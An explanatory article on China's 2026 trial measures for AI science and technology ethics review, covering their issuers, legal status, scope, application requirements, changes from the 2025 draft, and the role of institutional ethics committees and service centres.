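# China's 2026 trial measures on ethics review of artificial intelligence

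## What the measures are and where they came from

The Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), or 2026 Measures, are Chinese government rules on AI research and development. They require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to submit AI projects for review if the projects may pose ethical risks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and software, published them with nine other bodies in April 2026. The measures have 37 articles and an annex. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives an unofficial English translation of the full text.

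In an ethics review, a panel separate from the research team judges a research plan. The researchers describe what they want to do, what could go wrong and how they would prevent it. The panel weighs the expected benefit against the risk and approves the plan, sends it back for changes or refuses it. Hospitals have long reviewed experiments on patients this way. For an AI project, the panel looks at factors such as the training data, the model's design and the people who will use it.

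China already had rules for AI services offered to the public. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a lawyers' survey of Chinese AI regulation (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A similar duty has applied since January 2023 to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates text, voices, images or virtual persons. This registration, known as filing, concerns a service and its provider, whereas the ethics review concerns the research and development behind the service.

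The science and technology department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) describes the review process in an official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The head of a project applies to the ethics committee of the institution where the work takes place, or to a service centre, an outside body that reviews projects on commission and also offers training and advice. The committee or centre decides whether to accept the application and whether to use the general procedure, the simplified one for low risks, or the emergency one. It normally has 30 days to reach a decision on the project, and an applicant who disagrees can appeal to the same body. The annex lists three kinds of AI development (the re-examination list) that also need an expert re-examination before the final decision, in which a province or ministry convenes specialists to check the initial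 opinion. Approved projects then have follow-up reviews, generally at least every 12 months, or every six if they are on the list.

Article 15 lists six points for the panel to judge: human well-being, fairness and justice, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and the protection of privacy. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, named only the first three, so readers of the English-language press may have the wrong idea of what the panel judges.

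### Issuers, dates and legal rank

The covering notice, which GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* reproduces in English, carries these ten names, in this order:

- MIIT
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency
- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST)
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
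- the National Health Commission
- the People's Bank of China, the central bank
- the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with institutes across the country
- the China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella body of scientific societies

The articles assign tasks by name to only two of the departments. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates and guides the supervision of research ethics in all sciences. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology interprets the measures and, with the other departments, takes charge of AI ethics and coordinates emergency reviews. The two ministries draw up the re-examination list with other departments.

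The rest have a general duty under Article 29 to supervise AI ethics reviews in their own industries and systems. The articles do not define the boundaries between these systems. Presumably universities answer to the education ministry, hospitals to the health commission and farm research to the agriculture ministry, while the central bank oversees parts of finance and the CAC parts of the internet. The planning commission's share is less clear. The notice went to the signatories' provincial counterparts, so each signatory can at least act through those offices. The Academy of Sciences is unusual because its own institutes do AI research and must follow the rules it signed. The Association for Science and Technology fits best with the second chapter, which calls on scientific societies to help write standards, train people and inform the public.

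The ten bodies signed the notice on 20 March 2026 and MIIT published it on 2 April. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, a briefing for European standards bodies, also gives 2 April. Xinhua reported on the measures on 3 April, which Geopolitechs mistakenly gives as the date of issue. Under Article 37 the measures take effect on issue, but sources differ on the date. The Chinese text in *清风物语* (2026), a staff bulletin of the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives 20 March as the date of issue, while the law firm Han Kun (2026) treats 2 April as the date of both publication and entry into force. The 13-day difference is unlikely to matter for any project.

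English names for the measures can mislead. Xinhua called them a "trial guideline", and Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) called them a "pilot guideline". The Chinese title uses *banfa*, which translators usually render as "measures", whereas "guideline" suggests optional advice. Much of the second chapter is advice and encouragement, but the chapters on committees and procedure impose duties: institutions "shall" set up committees and project leaders "shall" apply for review. "Trial" translates *shixing*, a label for a first version that the issuers expect to revise. It does not postpone the duties, and the 2026 Measures have no expiry date. "Pilot" could also be confused with the separate pilot programme for trying out the review system, which MIIT announced in May (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

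The 2026 Measures do not state their legal class, which affects how binding they are, but their form suggests a "normative document", the lowest class in the Chinese hierarchy. At the top, below the constitution, are laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. Next are administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, then departmental rules issued by ministries, and finally normative documents, through which ministries instruct the authorities and institutions in their charge. 解 and colleagues describe Chinese AI regulation as a mixture of departmental rules and normative documents built on a few general laws. A minister publishes a departmental rule by signed order, and it normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The ten bodies instead issued the Measures under a notice with an ordinary file number, No. 75 of 2026, and with immediate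 effect. Ministries use the word "measures" for both classes. For example, the CAC and six other departments issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI by order, as a departmental rule.

The measures are a normative document, so they cannot create penalties under the Administrative Penalty Law. Article 32 instead refers violations to existing statutes, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

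### From norms to procedure

The ideas in the 2026 Measures date back to at least 2021. On 25 September that year, a national expert committee on AI governance published a set of ethics norms as guidance, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) posted them the next day (*《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布*, 2021). The norms contained six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The six basic requirements were to advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility and raise ethical literacy. The first four appear almost word for word in the 2026 review criteria, and responsibility appears as traceability.

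The first document to address institutions had much more political weight. In March 2022, a little over three years after the scandal over gene-edited babies, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued opinions on research ethics in every field of science. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The two offices conceded that China's arrangements for research ethics were incomplete and uneven between fields. They made universities, institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for the ethics of their own research, and singled out life science, medicine and AI as fields that need ethics committees.

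The 2022 Opinions already outline much of the review system in the 2026 measures. They call for regional and specialised review centres, a second expert review of high-risk projects, a fast procedure for emergencies, a way for institutions to recognise one another's reviews, and ethics norms specific to AI. They do not specify who applies to whom, which documents are required, or how long reviewers have.

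The 2023 Measures supplied rules that could be applied. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, the lawyers 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) judged the earlier documents to be broad guidance with few such rules, and advised companies that they might now need their own ethics committees. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies signed the Measures on 7 September 2023 and published them on 8 October, according to the ministry's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). The Measures took effect on 1 December and apply to all sciences. According to CSET's translation of the opening articles, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, four kinds of work need review: research on people, including research that uses their tissue or personal data; research on laboratory animals; work that involves neither but may pose risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development;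 and any other work the law prescribes.

The third group covers a good deal of AI, and the 2023 Measures also name AI systems explicitly. As CSET notes, their list of sensitive research includes models that can manipulate public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger life. Some AI projects in China had therefore needed an ethics review for more than two years when the 2026 measures appeared. Wei Yiming, an industry expert whom Yao quotes, calls the 2026 measures an extension and refinement of the existing framework.

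MIIT describes the relation between the two in similar terms. The 2023 Measures remain the general rules, and the 2026 Measures adapt them to AI in four main respects: the scope, the application papers, the points that reviewers examine and the use of the simplified procedure. For anything the newer text leaves out, Article 35 sends the reader back to the older one. Several articles do so on particular points too:

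| Subject | Article of the 2026 Measures | Where the rule stands in the 2023 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an ethics committee | 9 | Article 4 |
| Committee charter, membership and duties | 10 | Articles 5 to 8 |
| Follow-up review | 17 | Article 19 |
| Papers and panel for expert re-examination | 23 | Articles 27 to 30 |
| New review after a major change in risk | 25 | Article 20 |
| Registration and annual reports | 30 | Articles 43 to 45 |

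A company lawyer who reads only the 2026 text will therefore not find out whether the company needs a committee. The lawyer may also need to look beyond the two documents, because provinces and ministries may write more detailed rules of their own. A ministry's special rules for its industry take precedence if they agree with the spirit of the 2026 Measures.

### The 2025 draft and what changed

MIIT released a draft for public comment in August 2025, but sources disagree on the day. CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *China*, both give 7 August. China Law & Practice's *Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) gives 22 August. Comments closed on 22 September, so the public had either six and a half weeks or one month to respond.

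Eleven bodies backed the draft and ten backed the final text. The Ministry of Education joined, while the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the National Financial Regulatory Administration left. MIIT gave no reason in its one-sentence covering notice. The education ministry's absence from the draft was odd, since universities are first on the list of institutions that must set up committees and the ministry had signed the 2023 Measures. Losing the other two probably changes less than it seems to, because any institution that does risky AI research must seek review, whether or not its regulator signed, and Article 29 gives supervisory duties to departments in general.

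The title changed as well, from "management services" to "review and services". The old title described even the draft poorly, since the draft already had the committees, the three procedures and the expert re-examination. Both versions also set the same deadlines: 30 days for an ordinary decision, 72 hours in an emergency, and 12 or six months between follow-up reviews.

The larger changes are to the review criteria. The draft listed five points for reviewers to focus on. The last combined social value and human well-being with staff qualifications and emergency plans, and privacy had no heading. The final text puts well-being first and makes privacy a separate criterion. It also adds privacy to the general principles in Article 3 and removes respect for intellectual property from them.

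One change from the draft weakened the measures. The draft required applicants to assess the risks of a technology's "intended use, misuse, and abuse", but the final text requires them to assess only the risks of its expected application. Reviewers can still raise misuse when weighing risks against benefits, but applicants no longer have an express duty to consider it beforehand. Under the 2022 Opinions, researchers were supposed to avoid the misuse of their results and prevent their abuse. With a general-purpose model, the dangerous uses may well be the ones its developers did not intend.

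### The reasons MIIT gives

In its April 2026 explanation, MIIT begins with how fast AI is spreading through the economy and names two resulting harms, algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. It also cites the political mandate for the measures, which comes from the 2022 Opinions and a July 2024 meeting of the Party's Central Committee that again called for stronger governance of research ethics. Han Kun thinks the measures' main achievement is turning abstract principles into a procedure that companies can carry out and others can check.

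MIIT, whose job is to make industry grow, also presents the measures as a way to promote innovation while limiting its risks. It says companies lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for dealing with ethical problems. The chapter on services is meant to provide these, with particular help for small firms, and to lower compliance costs. Digital Policy Alert records another aim for the draft, which is to make it easier for Chinese AI businesses to enter global markets.

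MIIT barely mentions political control in its account of the background. But risks to public order are among those that bring a project under the measures, and systems that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions are one of the three kinds on the re-examination list. In the preface to its translation of the draft, CSET says more bluntly that the reviews are meant to confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order under the Communist Party.

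## Deciding whether a project needs review and preparing the application

The head of a project first decides whether the 2026 Measures apply. Article 12 requires an application for any activity within the scope of Article 2. If the head wrongly decides that the project is outside that scope, the team submits no application and no reviewer sees the project.

### The scope of Article 2

Article 2 covers AI research, technology development and "other activities" in mainland China that may pose ethical risks. It lists five areas of risk: human dignity, public order, life and health, the ecological environment, and sustainable development. A second clause adds any other scientific or technological work for which Chinese law requires an AI ethics review. Work with no possible ethical risk is outside the measures, so SESEC's description of them as a framework for all AI activities is too broad.

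Because the test is whether a project "may" cause harm, the project head needs to consider only whether harm is possible. Later, when reviewers choose a procedure, they consider how likely and how severe the harm is. Article 19 allows a simplified review for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, so even these projects need some review.

The ethics measures set no threshold of computing power, model size or number of users, so they can apply to a two-person team with a small model. Article 12 also provides for developers who belong to no institution. Some other Chinese rules do set thresholds. For example, the rules on companion AI in force since July 2026 require a provider to carry out a safety assessment once it has 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, among other triggers, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) from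 the law firm Han Kun.

Four of the five areas of risk come from the 2023 Measures. Human dignity is new, and it matters for AI because a humiliating deepfake can wrong someone without injuring their health or disturbing public order. The list may be open-ended, because the Chinese text in *清风物语* ends it with *deng*, which usually means "and so on" but can also just close a list. The Geopolitechs translation omits the word.

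Projects that use personal data have a separate reason to apply for review. The 2023 Measures require review of research on people, including work with their personal data, regardless of risk. Read literally, this covers most models trained on text and images from the internet. A committee might limit the requirement to studies that recruit or observe people, but a team that uses personal data should not assume that a harmless purpose exempts its project.

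"Other activities" probably includes making products. The 2021 ethics norms group research, technology development and product making together, and put supply and use in separate groups. If the 2026 Measures follow the same division, a hospital can start using a finished diagnostic program without an ethics review, but needs one if it retrains the program on its own patients' scans. The consultancy Cisema likewise sees the measures as governing how organisations develop, evaluate and oversee AI, and says they create no new approval route for products.

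### Five kinds of project

Training a base model, a general model that developers later adapt to many tasks, almost certainly needs review. Such a model can produce false medical advice or political propaganda, and its training data usually contains personal information. If the model can sway public opinion, it may also fall on the re-examination list. The measures do not specify whether an application covers a single run, a model or a whole research programme, and a laboratory may run hundreds of small experiments before the main training run. One application for the programme looks workable, since Article 19 allows simplified review of small changes to an approved plan if they do not worsen the balance of risk and benefit.

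Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of data. Developers often do this with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The measures make no exception for work on someone else's model, so whether a project needs review depends largely on its new purpose. A team that tunes a model to counsel depressed teenagers needs a review, while a team that tunes the same model to sort photographs of machine parts has little to declare. The original developer's approval is unlikely to help either team, because Article 18 provides for mutual recognition of reviews between institutions that work on a project together, and downloading a model hardly counts as collaboration.

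Article 2 expressly includes scientific research, so academic work on algorithms has no general exemption. A proof about how fast a training method converges should fall outside the measures because it has no visible path to harm. Work on medical scans is covered, since it uses patients' data and may lead to clinical use. In August 2026 a subcommittee of the national science ethics committee published ethics guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging, which cover algorithm development as well as trials and clinical use (Beijing Daily, *我国人工智能医学影像研究迎来首部专项伦理指引*, 2026). A new method of cloning voices, tested only on public recordings, is harder to classify. Even if the researchers plan no product, the method has obvious harmful uses, and the word "may" in the measures favours review.

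Article 2 does not distinguish between internal tools and services to the public. Internal tools are easy to overlook because the filing rules concern public services. But a program that ranks job applicants or sets drivers' shifts can harm people who never chose to use it. Under Article 15, reviewers consider access to opportunities and "algorithmic exploitation", which means using software to pressure people into doing more work. A program that summarises meetings will usually pose no more than everyday risks and so qualify for the simplified procedure.

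Whether the measures cover a foreign firm's laboratory depends on where the work takes place. CSET notes that the Chinese term for "within the borders" refers to the mainland and excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The measures therefore cover an American company's laboratory in Shanghai but not its laboratory in Hong Kong. They have no rule for a project in which engineers in Shanghai prepare the data and colleagues in California train the model. In general advice to multinationals, JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests separate system designs, data strategies and compliance plans for China. That would at least make it clearer which work a Chinese committee has to review.

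### Doubtful cases and legal advice

Some of the uncertainty arises because the measures do not define AI. A bank that scores borrowers with a simple statistical formula, for example, cannot tell from the measures whether it is doing AI research and development. Shenzhen's *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), a local law to promote the AI industry, does define the term in its second article. The measures also have no transitional rule for projects that were already under way in April 2026.

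The legal scholar 赵精武 (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, had already criticised China's AI ethics reviews as vague in scope, standards and procedure, and often an empty formality in practice. The 2026 Measures give some detail on standards and procedure, but their scope is still very open, so institutions have to do much of the work of classifying projects themselves. As 周维佳, 孙悦 and 周吉银 (2024) point out in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, the 2023 Measures call for institutions to establish their own risk assessment methods. Two universities may well classify the same project differently as a result.

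段 and colleagues advise companies to think about ethics review while they design a product, well before launch. They suggest checking three things:

- whether any function substantially affects users' psychology, emotions or behaviour
- whether the project might be on the re-examination list
- whether the company has the technology and procedures to identify risks, intervene and trace responsibility

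These checks work best for companion robots and similar products, the main subject of their commentary. A company could answer no to the first two for a program that ranks job applicants and still need a review under Article 2. The lawyers also recommend that small firms without a committee approach a service centre early so the review does not delay the launch. In *Information Technology 2026*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly advise companies to consider compliance with technology law in general from early design through data collection, training and deployment.

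If a team is unsure whether its project needs review, it is probably safer to apply. The committee can decline the application, which gives the team a record that it asked, or use the simplified procedure, which needs only two reviewers. Article 12 sets no date for applying, but Geopolitechs interprets the process as requiring approval before work starts.

### The project plan

The project head submits a project plan, a risk assessment and a written commitment to the institution's ethics committee or to a service centre. The table lists what the plan must contain, using the invented example of a company that wants to rank job applicants by computer.

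| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Background, purpose and schedule | Recruiters cannot read 40,000 applications a year; six months of development, then a three-month trial |
| Institutions' legal credentials, staff and funding | Business licence; two engineers and a recruiter; company budget |
| How the algorithms work | A fine-tuned open-weight language model scores each CV against the job description |
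| Data sources and how the team obtains the data | Five years of applications and hiring decisions from company records |
| Methods of testing | Compare the scores of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, age or home province |
| Resulting software or hardware | A ranking program within the recruitment system |
| Expected field of use and user groups | Office jobs; the company's recruiters |

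Even a short plan like this helps reviewers find possible problems. The past hiring decisions may contain prejudices that the model would learn, and the applicants sent in their CVs to get a job, not to train a model. The last row names only the recruiters who will use the program, but a careful plan would also name the applicants whose chances depend on it.

The 2025 draft also required applicants to describe the types of data, how they would clean them and the steps for carrying out the project. The final text drops these items, but reviewers must still judge whether the criteria for selecting training data are reasonable. An applicant who does not explain how the data are cleaned can expect a question about it.

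### A usable risk assessment

The risk assessment must describe the potential ethical risks of the technology's expected application and how the team will monitor them, give early warning, and prevent and control them. It must also include an emergency plan. The draft did not list monitoring measures or an emergency plan among the application papers.

Article 12 prescribes no form or scale for the assessment, but other articles indicate what reviewers need. Reviewers choose the procedure by the likelihood and severity of the risks, so the assessment has to estimate both. They also weigh risks against benefits, which requires some evidence of each. *人工智能风险治理报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2024) proposes identifying risks, assessing them and then responding, all within an overall system of governance.

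For the job-applicant program, the team might identify the risk that it may rank women lower because the company used to hire few of them. To assess this risk, the team runs pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex through the program and records how often the scores differ and by how much. The harm is serious, since a rejected applicant loses the chance of a job and will probably never find out why. The team corrects the model and tests it again, and recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs. Each month someone compares the proportion of women on the shortlists with the proportion in the applicant pool. If the gap exceeds a limit set in advance, a named manager switches the program off and the recruiters go back to reading every CV.

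A weak assessment would fit almost any project. It might warn of "possible bias" and promise "stronger management" without naming who could be harmed, what test would reveal the problem or who would act. It might also rate every risk low without giving reasons. Reviewers can also compare the assessment with the project plan. If the plan mentions use in hospitals but the assessment covers only data leaks, the team has not considered wrong diagnoses. Applicants have a motive to play down the risks, because a low rating can get them the simplified procedure.

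The written commitment is a promise to follow AI ethics and research integrity requirements. The measures provide no standard wording for it. The commitment may make it harder for a project head to claim later not to have known the requirements, but it gives reviewers no information about the project and cannot make up for a poor assessment.

### The removal of misuse and abuse

The narrowing of the risk assessment is in the original Chinese, not just the translation. Article 12 refers only to *yuqi yingyong*, "expected application". The draft listed misuse and abuse separately from intended use, which is evidence against reading "expected" to cover any application a developer can foresee, including a harmful one.

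There are reasonable arguments for the change. A general-purpose technology has many possible misuses, and a university team working far from any product can do little more than guess at them. Applicants would spend time listing remote dangers, and reviewers would learn little from the lists. MIIT also wants to keep compliance costs low, particularly for small firms. Other rules deal with harmful services once they reach the public. The prevention plan must also address ethical risks that may arise, and that wording is not limited to expected applications.

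The arguments against the change are stronger for powerful or widely available models. Developers know best what their system can do, and they can change its design most easily before they build it. Once they release a model's weights, they cannot take them back if criminals misuse them. In April 2025, four months before the draft appeared, a research institute under MIIT published *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究*, which divides AI's ethical risks into five types and includes misuse and abuse among the social risks. MIIT itself gives deepfakes as a reason for the measures. Yet a company developing voice cloning for audiobooks could describe the risks to listeners and narrators and leave out telephone fraud.

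Reviewers choose between a full and a simplified review based on the application, so an assessment that leaves out misuse can also make a dangerous project look routine. Two reviewers might then approve it in a simplified review without anyone raising the risk of misuse.

The drafters could have met the objection about endless lists by requiring applicants to describe only reasonably foreseeable misuse. This would have added little work for a program that sorts machine parts, and it would have covered some of the most serious risks of a base model. Provinces and ministries can still add this requirement in their detailed rules under Article 34. A committee can also ask for the information now, because Article 12's list of application papers is not exhaustive.

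## Setting up an ethics committee or using a service centre

The completed application goes to a service centre only if the project head's institution has no ethics committee, or has one that is unable to carry out the review. The institution first has to know whether it must have a committee.

### Who must have a committee

Article 9 of the 2026 Measures requires institutions that do AI work to establish ethics committees, but only in line with Article 4 of the 2023 Measures. Under Article 4, in CSET's translation, an institution working in a field such as AI, medicine or the life sciences must have a committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other institutions that need ethics reviews may set one up if it suits their circumstances. In the introduction to its translation of the 2026 Measures, Geopolitechs writes that all universities, research institutions and companies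 engaged in AI development must establish committees, which is too broad.

Article 9's duty to set up a committee probably applies only to institutions that meet the condition in Article 4, although a lawyer could argue, less convincingly, that Article 9 borrows only the manner of setting one up and that the duty falls on everyone. Apart from the condition, Article 4 says little about an institution's committee except that it needs staff, offices, money and independence. Article 9 repeats all of this, so its reference to Article 4 would add little without the condition. Article 12 also makes arrangements for institutions that have no committee, which would be odd if every institution had to have one.

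Neither set of measures defines "ethically sensitive". The best guide is probably the list of research that needs expert re-examination, since MOST drew up the 2023 version for work with considerable ethical risks. A company whose algorithms can sway public opinion should therefore assume that it needs a committee. But sensitive areas may well extend beyond the list. For example, a supervisor could call a program that ranks job applicants sensitive even though it is not on the list.

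The 2025 draft required institutions "with the necessary prerequisites" (CSET's translation) to set up an ethics committee. The Chinese phrase, which the Shanghai newspaper 新民晚报 quoted in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), is *you tiaojian de danwei*, roughly "institutions that have the means". The duty thus depended on an institution's resources, whereas in the final text it depends on what the institution studies.

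| Institution | 2025 draft | 2026 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, sensitive research | Must have a committee | Must have a committee |
| Large company, no sensitive research | Must have a committee | May have one |
| Small firm, sensitive research | Probably exempt | Must have a committee |
| Small firm, no sensitive research | Probably exempt | May have one |

The final rule matches the duty to the risk more closely, because a small firm can build a dangerous system. It also puts the duty on some of the firms least able to carry it out. The change makes little difference to the largest developers, since nearly all of them have at least one sensitive project.

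### Members and duties

A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair and deputy chairs. Under Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, the members must include scientists from the relevant fields, specialists in subjects such as ethics and law, men and women, and people from outside the institution. In ethnic minority areas, some members must also know local conditions. A term lasts up to five years, and members can serve any number of terms. Article 10 of the 2026 Measures adds that an AI committee must have experts in the technology, its applications, ethics and law.

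The expert in applications may be the most useful of these. An engineer can explain how a model scores a CV, but a recruiter knows what happens to applicants with low scores. The company with the job-ranking program might form a committee of two engineers from other teams, a recruiter, the head of compliance, a data protection lawyer, a university ethicist and an outside researcher who studies discrimination at work. The ethicist and the researcher would satisfy the rule on outside members, because the 2023 Measures set no minimum number or share. The company would not need to include a job applicant, because the rules do not require committees to include users or the people a system affects.

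Article 5 gives the committee seven duties:

- writing its own procedures
- advising researchers and guiding their risk assessments
- reviewing projects and supervising them throughout
- deciding whether a project is on the re-examination list
- training its members and the institution's researchers
- receiving complaints and helping to investigate them
- registering with the authorities and reporting to them

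This is a lot of work for committee members, most of whom have other jobs. A committee that guides a team's risk assessment will probably receive a better application, but it may be slow to find fault with an assessment it helped to shape. If the committee wrongly decides that a project is not on the re-examination list, outside experts may never review it.

The committee must also adopt a charter and rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and record-keeping. Members need a good record in research integrity and the ability to conduct ethics reviews. They must attend meetings, give independent opinions, withdraw when they have a conflict of interest and take regular training. The 2023 Measures prescribe no course, examination or minimum hours for this training. Certification could partly make up for the lack of detail, but it is voluntary. 周维佳 and colleagues point out that several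 certification schemes already exist for medical ethics committees, and expect a single official standard to improve the quality of reviews.

According to 周维佳 and colleagues, a hospital with a well-run medical ethics committee generally does not need a second one for the 2023 Measures, as long as the existing committee can handle both medical reviews and those under the Measures. To review AI projects, the committee would presumably have to add members who understand AI.

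### What service centres may do

Article 11 of the 2026 Measures allows provinces and central ministries to set up service centres. They do so by "relying on" existing organisations, so a centre will often be part of a university or research institute. It must have standard procedures and full-time staff who can review AI projects, and the province or ministry supervises it. Like a committee, a centre can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. It also provides training and advice, and can carry out expert re-examinations for the authorities.

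Service centres are largely new. The 2023 Measures only called for exploring regional and specialised review centres, and directed institutions without a suitable committee to commission another institution's committee in writing. It is unclear whether institutions can still do this for AI projects. Article 12 of the 2026 Measures mentions only service centres, but the 2023 Measures apply to anything the 2026 Measures don't cover. Provinces don't have to set up a centre, and the question will matter most in those without one.

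Article 11 of the final text also forbids a centre to carry out both the first review and the re-examination of the same project. For example, if a centre approves a companion robot that strongly affects its users' emotions, the province must have specialists check the approval, because such robots are on the re-examination list. Under the draft, the province could have entrusted this check to the centre that had approved the robot.

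The ban does not cover advice, so a centre may advise a firm on its application and then review it, much as a committee may. The measures also do not stop a firm from applying to another centre after one has refused it. They do not mention fees. If centres come to depend on fees from the firms they review, they will have a reason to be lenient, and the province or ministry will have to watch for this.

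### A large laboratory, a start-up and a researcher without an employer

A large laboratory that trains base models almost certainly needs its own committee. Having one is also practical, because its members can question the engineers, look at confidential data and follow a project for years. The laboratory cannot switch to a service centre just because it expects the centre to be faster or friendlier. Article 12 allows an institution to use a centre only when it has no committee or its committee cannot do the review. MIIT writes in its explanation that applicants go to a committee "or" a centre, which makes the choice seem freer than it is. But a laboratory that normally makes chatbots could reasonably send a surgical robot to a centre with medical expertise.

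A committee of seven is a heavy burden for a start-up with 12 employees. The rules set no upper limit on outside members, so the firm could fill most of the seats with them, but it would have to find them and brief them on every project. 周维佳 and colleagues doubt that small and medium-sized firms can run a proper committee alone, and expect them to depend heavily on local authorities. A service centre is the obvious solution, but if the start-up's research is sensitive, Article 9 still requires a committee, even though Article 12 accepts the centre's review. The measures contain no exemption, although the authorities seem unlikely to pursue a firm whose project a centre has properly reviewed. The firm also remains responsible for managing its ethics reviews, whoever carries them out.

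The promised help for small firms is vague so far. Article 5 calls for more support and services for them in ethics review but doesn't mention a subsidy, a fee waiver or a date. Article 6 encourages the development of shared datasets and general tools for assessing and auditing risk, which could save small firms some of the cost. In *AI与伦理* (2026), an article in the newspaper 中国科学报, the hospital research manager Liu Yao gives an example of what such tools can do. He describes how AI agents can check applications for gaps and contradictions before the experts see them, such as a research plan for 20 patients with a consent form for 200. Liu would leave the committee to weigh risks and benefits.

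Small firms may also benefit from the Chinese society for science and technology ethics, which scholars founded in Shanghai in late November 2026. 科技日报, the science ministry's newspaper, reports in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) that the society plans to work on standards, training and advice. At the founding meeting, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan said that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures. This will be a bigger problem for a firm with no ethicist on staff than for a large laboratory.

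A researcher without an employer has to commission a "qualified" service centre, a term the measures do not explain. Such people could already commission a review under the 2023 Measures, but this is lost in CSET's English translation. Where the Chinese text of Article 13 refers to people who belong to no institution, the translation has an institution that "has no personnel". According to 周维佳 and colleagues, independent researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution to do research. They add that nobody has yet worked out how to control the quality of this research or follow it up after approval. A programmer who trains a model at home and publishes its weights would be particularly hard to follow up. If the model is on the re-examination list, the programmer also has no institution to apply for the re-examination, as Article 22 requires.

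### The committees that exist

In 2024, a few months after the 2023 Measures took effect, 周维佳 and colleagues reported that most companies and research institutes working on AI and other new technologies had no ethics committee. Some knew they should have one and deliberately avoided setting one up. Universities had done better, but mainly in their medical schools. Small or secret research institutes mostly had none. The article is an expert assessment with no count of its own, so it gives no percentages.

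Some large companies did have committees. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, founded one with seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy, who sit with staff from its research, legal and compliance departments. Alibaba Cloud reports that Cheng Li, then the group's chief technology officer, was to head the committee and wanted it to be a "gatekeeper" for innovation. The committee seems to have lasted, since a speaker's biography from the University of Hong Kong (2025) names its head researcher.

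A more recent example is Soul App, a social network where people can also talk to AI characters. It founded a committee on 23 June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). The chair is again the chief technology officer, Tao Ming. The outside members come from ethics, law, sociology, internet governance and youth research. The committee will assess new technologies and products in advance, set the company's ethics strategy, train staff and deal with incidents. Groups of employees will help it with subjects such as privacy and protecting minors. Outside members can raise concerns that a product team trying to make its characters more lifelike might not. One of them, Li Qingchuan of a Shanghai youth research centre, wants AI characters either to remain recognisably non-human or to carry clearer notices, so that teenagers always know what they are talking to.

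Research institutions are still building their committees too. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences signed the 2023 Measures but did not unveil an academic ethics review committee until July 2026, as Xinhua reported in *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). The committee is not specific to AI, although the academy issued rules on using AI in research at the same event.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well these committees work. The 2023 Measures call for reviewers to publish their procedures, but not their decisions. The Alibaba and Soul announcements describe members and aims but mention no project that either committee has changed or refused, which is unsurprising for Soul, whose committee was only days old. Institutions must register their committees on a national platform, so the authorities should eventually know how many there are, but the measures do not require them to publish the number.

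The complaints about quality come mostly from medicine, where committees have the longest experience. 中国科学报 quotes Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, who says that committees vary widely in ability and that members need specialist knowledge as well as ethical awareness. Liu says a committee that lacks the right expert for subjects such as brain-computer interfaces or stem cells should at least bring in an independent adviser. 周维佳 and colleagues report that, because funding applications have strict deadlines, some committees stamp the papers without a real review, and some never conduct one even after the project is funded. New AI committees will probably have similar problems, since hospitals still have them after years of practice.

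### Judging an employer's projects

Even an expert committee may be too close to the company whose projects it reviews. Most of its members can be company employees, and the company pays for its staff and offices. A refusal could force the company to abandon a product on which it has already spent a great deal, and employees who voted against the product would still work for the managers who wanted it.

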